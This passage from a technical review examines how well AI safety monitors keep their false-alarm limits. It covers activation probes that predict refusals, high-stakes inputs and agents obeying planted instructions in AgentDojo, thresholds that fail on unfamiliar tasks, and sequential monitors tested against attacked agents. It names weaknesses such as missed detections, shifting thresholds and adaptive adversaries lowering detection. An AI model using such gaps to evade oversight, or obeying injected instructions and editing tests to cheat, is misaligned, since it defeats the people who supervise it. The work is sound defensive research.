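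A weaker guarantee, which limits the false-alarm rate only on average over the calibration samples that might have been drawn, needs fewer runs. For a 1% limit, it needs 99 runs instead of 299, but any particular threshold may exceed that limit. Huang and colleagues, who monitor agents' step records, chose thresholds this way with a 10% limit. Their calibration sets held between 136 and 1,111 successful runs, and the average false-alarm rate on test runs was between 7% and 13%, depending on the benchmark and on how far ahead the monitor predicted.

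The highest rates came from customer-service tasks, where all 18 trained monitors exceeded 10%. With 718 successful runs for calibration and 718 for testing, chance would typically move the rate by about 1.6 percentage points, so it could just about explain the worst result, 13.1%. The test was also easy, because the test runs were new attempts at tasks already in the training data.

Every later run uses the same threshold, so a chance error in calibrating it affects them all. *Profile monitoring of random functions with Gaussian process basis expansions* (2025) shows that an estimated threshold makes false alarms at different times dependent, even if the scores themselves are independent. The waiting time until a false alarm then no longer follows a geometric distribution (the discrete version of the exponential), so an engineer cannot safely convert an average run length (ARL) into the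 probability of a false alarm per run.

### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao tested whether activation monitors remain useful with thresholds certified in this way. For each monitor, Gao set thresholds for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on safe cases that were not used in training, and fixed them before the final test. The four settings differ in what the monitor predicts and in what counts as one case:

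- Models Under Pressure (MUP): whether an input is high-stakes. Each input is a case.
- LASR: whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, predicted before it writes anything. Each request is a case.
- AgentDojo: whether a Qwen agent that has just read a planted instruction will carry it out. Each case is a task and an attack, which the agent attempts ten times.
- ST-WebAgentBench: whether a web agent will fail its task, predicted before each browser action. Each case is a task template that covers several runs.

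In AgentDojo, a case counts as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts exceeds the threshold, and as caught if any unsafe attempt does. A case with both kinds of attempt counts toward both rates. At the 5% limit, a text-only monitor caught five of 14 unsafe cases when Gao counted one attempt per case, but only two of 38 when Gao counted all ten. Counting ten attempts suits a system that retries its tasks, and Gao warns against applying the results to a system that does not.

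The table shows the main activation monitor in each setting. Its last two columns give the share of safe test cases with a false alarm and the share of unsafe cases caught.

| Setting | Safe calibration cases | AUROC | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUP | 69 | 0.94 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.93 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.80 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
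| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold |

Another AgentDojo monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, ranked single attempts with an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% limit it detected none of the 38 unsafe cases. Because the sample is small (two cases short of Gao's planned minimum), the true detection rate could be as high as 9%, which would still be poor.

A monitor can fail this way despite a high AUROC, because AUROC averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe attempts, while a strict threshold depends on the few highest-scoring safe attempts. Suppose 6% of safe attempts score above every unsafe attempt and the other 94% score below every unsafe attempt. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that only 5% of safe attempts exceed would catch no unsafe attempts.

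Gao found the reverse effect in LASR. Training a monitor to perform well at low false-alarm rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit the monitor caught 81% of cases instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This was an exploratory result on test data Gao had already seen, and a similar attempt at the 5% limit made detection worse.

The 10% threshold in AgentDojo failed for a different reason. The calibration cases supported a false-alarm rate of at most 8.9% with 95% confidence, but 14 of the 75 safe test cases (18.7%) exceeded the threshold. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the chance of so many false alarms would be about 0.2%. The test cases involved different user tasks, which probably explains the higher rate. The text monitor had 15 false alarms on the same cases, so the problem is not specific to activations.

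ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 safe calibration cases, and even a 10% limit requires 29. With so few cases, Gao's procedure sets an infinite threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention because a monitor that cannot raise an alarm also has no false alarms.

Adding activations to text features improved detection in two settings. In MUP, adding them to a monitor based on the words of the input raised detection at the 5% limit from 38% to 64% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 15 to 43 percentage points). In LASR, detection rose from 61% to 72% (gain of 8 to 14 points), although the text monitor already included predictions from a larger language model. The gains were smaller at the 10% limit, and the one in MUP could have been due to chance. In AgentDojo, adding activations did not help at either limit.

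The audit tested thresholds on recorded attempts, so no alarm stopped an agent. Gao used the highest score rather than accumulating evidence from one score to the next. A CUSUM might separate the cases better, but certifying its threshold in the same way would require just as many safe cases.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar tasks

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its false-alarm rate on other harmless data. Most measurements of it come from single prompts, not agent runs. They suggest that a probe's ranking transfers better than its threshold.

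*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) describes a probe that detects from activations whether a model is complying with a request. The researchers fitted the probe and set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate in each of 20 subject areas, then tested both in every other area. The AUROC was at least 0.79 in all 380 combinations. The median false-alarm rate was 7%, but in the worst twentieth of combinations it was about 26% to 31% or higher. An engineer who tested only one new area would probably not find these high rates.

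Recalibrating the threshold often corrects a false-alarm rate that has risen on new prompts. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), a threshold set to flag 5% of one collection of harmless prompts flagged 27% to 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which sound dangerous but are harmless. Resetting the threshold on other XSTest prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, and one of the transferred probes still caught 81% of unsafe prompts.

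Certifying a threshold does not help when the probe responds to something other than what it is meant to detect. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five activation monitors that had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad mixture of harmful and harmless requests. With the same thresholds, the monitors wrongly flagged 48 to 69 of 70 harmless prompts that were each closely matched to a harmful one. Choosing new thresholds from similar matched pairs still left error rates of 23% to 33%. A coding agent that edits tests with permission and one that edits them to cheat would form a similar pair.

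The size of the shift varies. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), 10% of tokens in general text exceeded the threshold for a token-level activation score, but the rate on other data ranged from 3.8% to 12.7%. Text monitors have the same weakness. The one in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) flagged none of 192 harmless replies during calibration, but on new kinds of request it flagged 8% of one model's harmless replies and 36% of another's. An e-process guarantee doesn't help either once its null hypothesis fails. *The Premise Is the Problem* replayed detectors with guaranteed ARLs on 405 recorded streams with no real change, and the detectors raised an alarm in every stream, even with a guaranteed ARL of 100,000.

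For agents, a large number of calibration runs may contain few independent cases. If an engineer collects 300 runs from ten code repositories, and the false-alarm rate depends mainly on the repository, she has closer to ten independent cases than 300. That is too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm limit on new repositories.

### Two sequential monitors on recorded tasks

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* tests monitors that accumulate evidence from task outcomes rather than activations. Each observation records whether an AgentDojo agent violated a security goal during one task. The test replays each recorded stream from its first task and stops at the first alarm.

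One monitor uses a likelihood ratio that compares a fixed violation rate of 50% with a harmless rate of 5%. Each violation multiplies the ratio by 10, and each task without one multiplies it by 0.53. The monitor raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. The other monitor averages the likelihood ratios for several possible violation rates and uses the same threshold.

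The table shows the results on 48 streams of four tasks, in which the agent was under attack throughout.

| | Fixed ratio | Averaged ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Streams with an alarm | 31 | 25 |
| Streams that ended before an alarm | 17 | 23 |
| Mean delay when an alarm came | 2.68 tasks | 2.36 tasks |
| Mean delay with each miss counted as 4 tasks | 3.15 tasks | 3.15 tasks |
| Violations per stream | 1.56 | 1.56 |

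The monitor with averaged ratios has a shorter average delay only because it missed the slowest detections. The fixed monitor's 31 delays total 83 tasks, and the other monitor's 25 total 59. The fixed monitor's six extra alarms therefore account for 24 tasks, or four each, so they all came at the last task. That was too late to prevent any violations, which is why both monitors allowed the same number. Without a monitor, the average was 2.00 violations.

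The delays that Itkin averaged over detected false passages had the same flaw. Under a stricter threshold, the slowest detections are the first to become misses, because the run ends before they occur. The average excludes misses, so the delay can appear to shorten.

Longer streams did not solve the problem. In one set of 50 streams with eight tasks each, the fixed monitor raised 17 alarms and the other monitor 14, so at least 66% of the streams ended without an alarm with each monitor. Violations were less frequent in this set, averaging 1.72 per stream, and a single violation cannot trigger either monitor.

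Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 48 harmless streams of four tasks. This is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the agent committed no recorded violations in those streams, so a monitor that counts violations had nothing to count. An adversary that adapts to a monitor could also make the monitor's detection rate much lower than the rate measured on recorded streams.

### An evaluation that would settle the question

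A decisive test would need long agent runs with activations recorded at every token. Some runs would be harmless throughout. In the others, the agent would start well and then go wrong, and annotators who had not seen the scores would mark the step where it did. *HelpMeOut* (2026) does something similar for household tasks, with 175 episodes in which an error begins before the end and 188 correct episodes for counting false alarms. One of its measures counts an alarm as correct only at the exact step where the error begins, which would be too strict for a CUSUM because it usually needs several observations after a change to raise an alarm.

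The researchers would set every threshold on harmless runs alone and fix it before the test. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for CUSUM and four other detectors, which read measures of a dialogue at each turn. The procedure uses only stable dialogues to choose the threshold, taking the most sensitive one that keeps the share of those dialogues with at least one alarm within a limit. In dialogues that contain a change, an alarm counts as a detection only if it comes within 33 turns of the change.

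For agents, the test runs should come from tasks outside the calibration set, with only one run per task, so that the runs are independent. A 1% false-alarm limit would require at least 299 harmless runs for calibration. Confirming it with 95% confidence would require another 299 with no false alarms, or 473 with at most one. A 5% limit would require only 59 runs for calibration and 93 for a test that allows one false alarm.

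Every detector would read the same runs at the same false-alarm rate per run. The comparison should include a CUSUM, a lightly smoothed probe score, an e-detector and a monitor that sees only the text, along with deterministic checks where somebody can write them. If the agent goes wrong at token ν, the alarm comes at T, and R tokens remain in the run after ν, the delay to average is

min(T − ν, R),

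with R used whenever the detector misses the change. An alarm before ν would count as a false alarm. In the coding example, a miss would cost 70,000 tokens, so a detector that catches nine changes in ten after 100 tokens each would have an average delay of about 7,100 tokens. One that catches all of them after 2,000 tokens would do much better.
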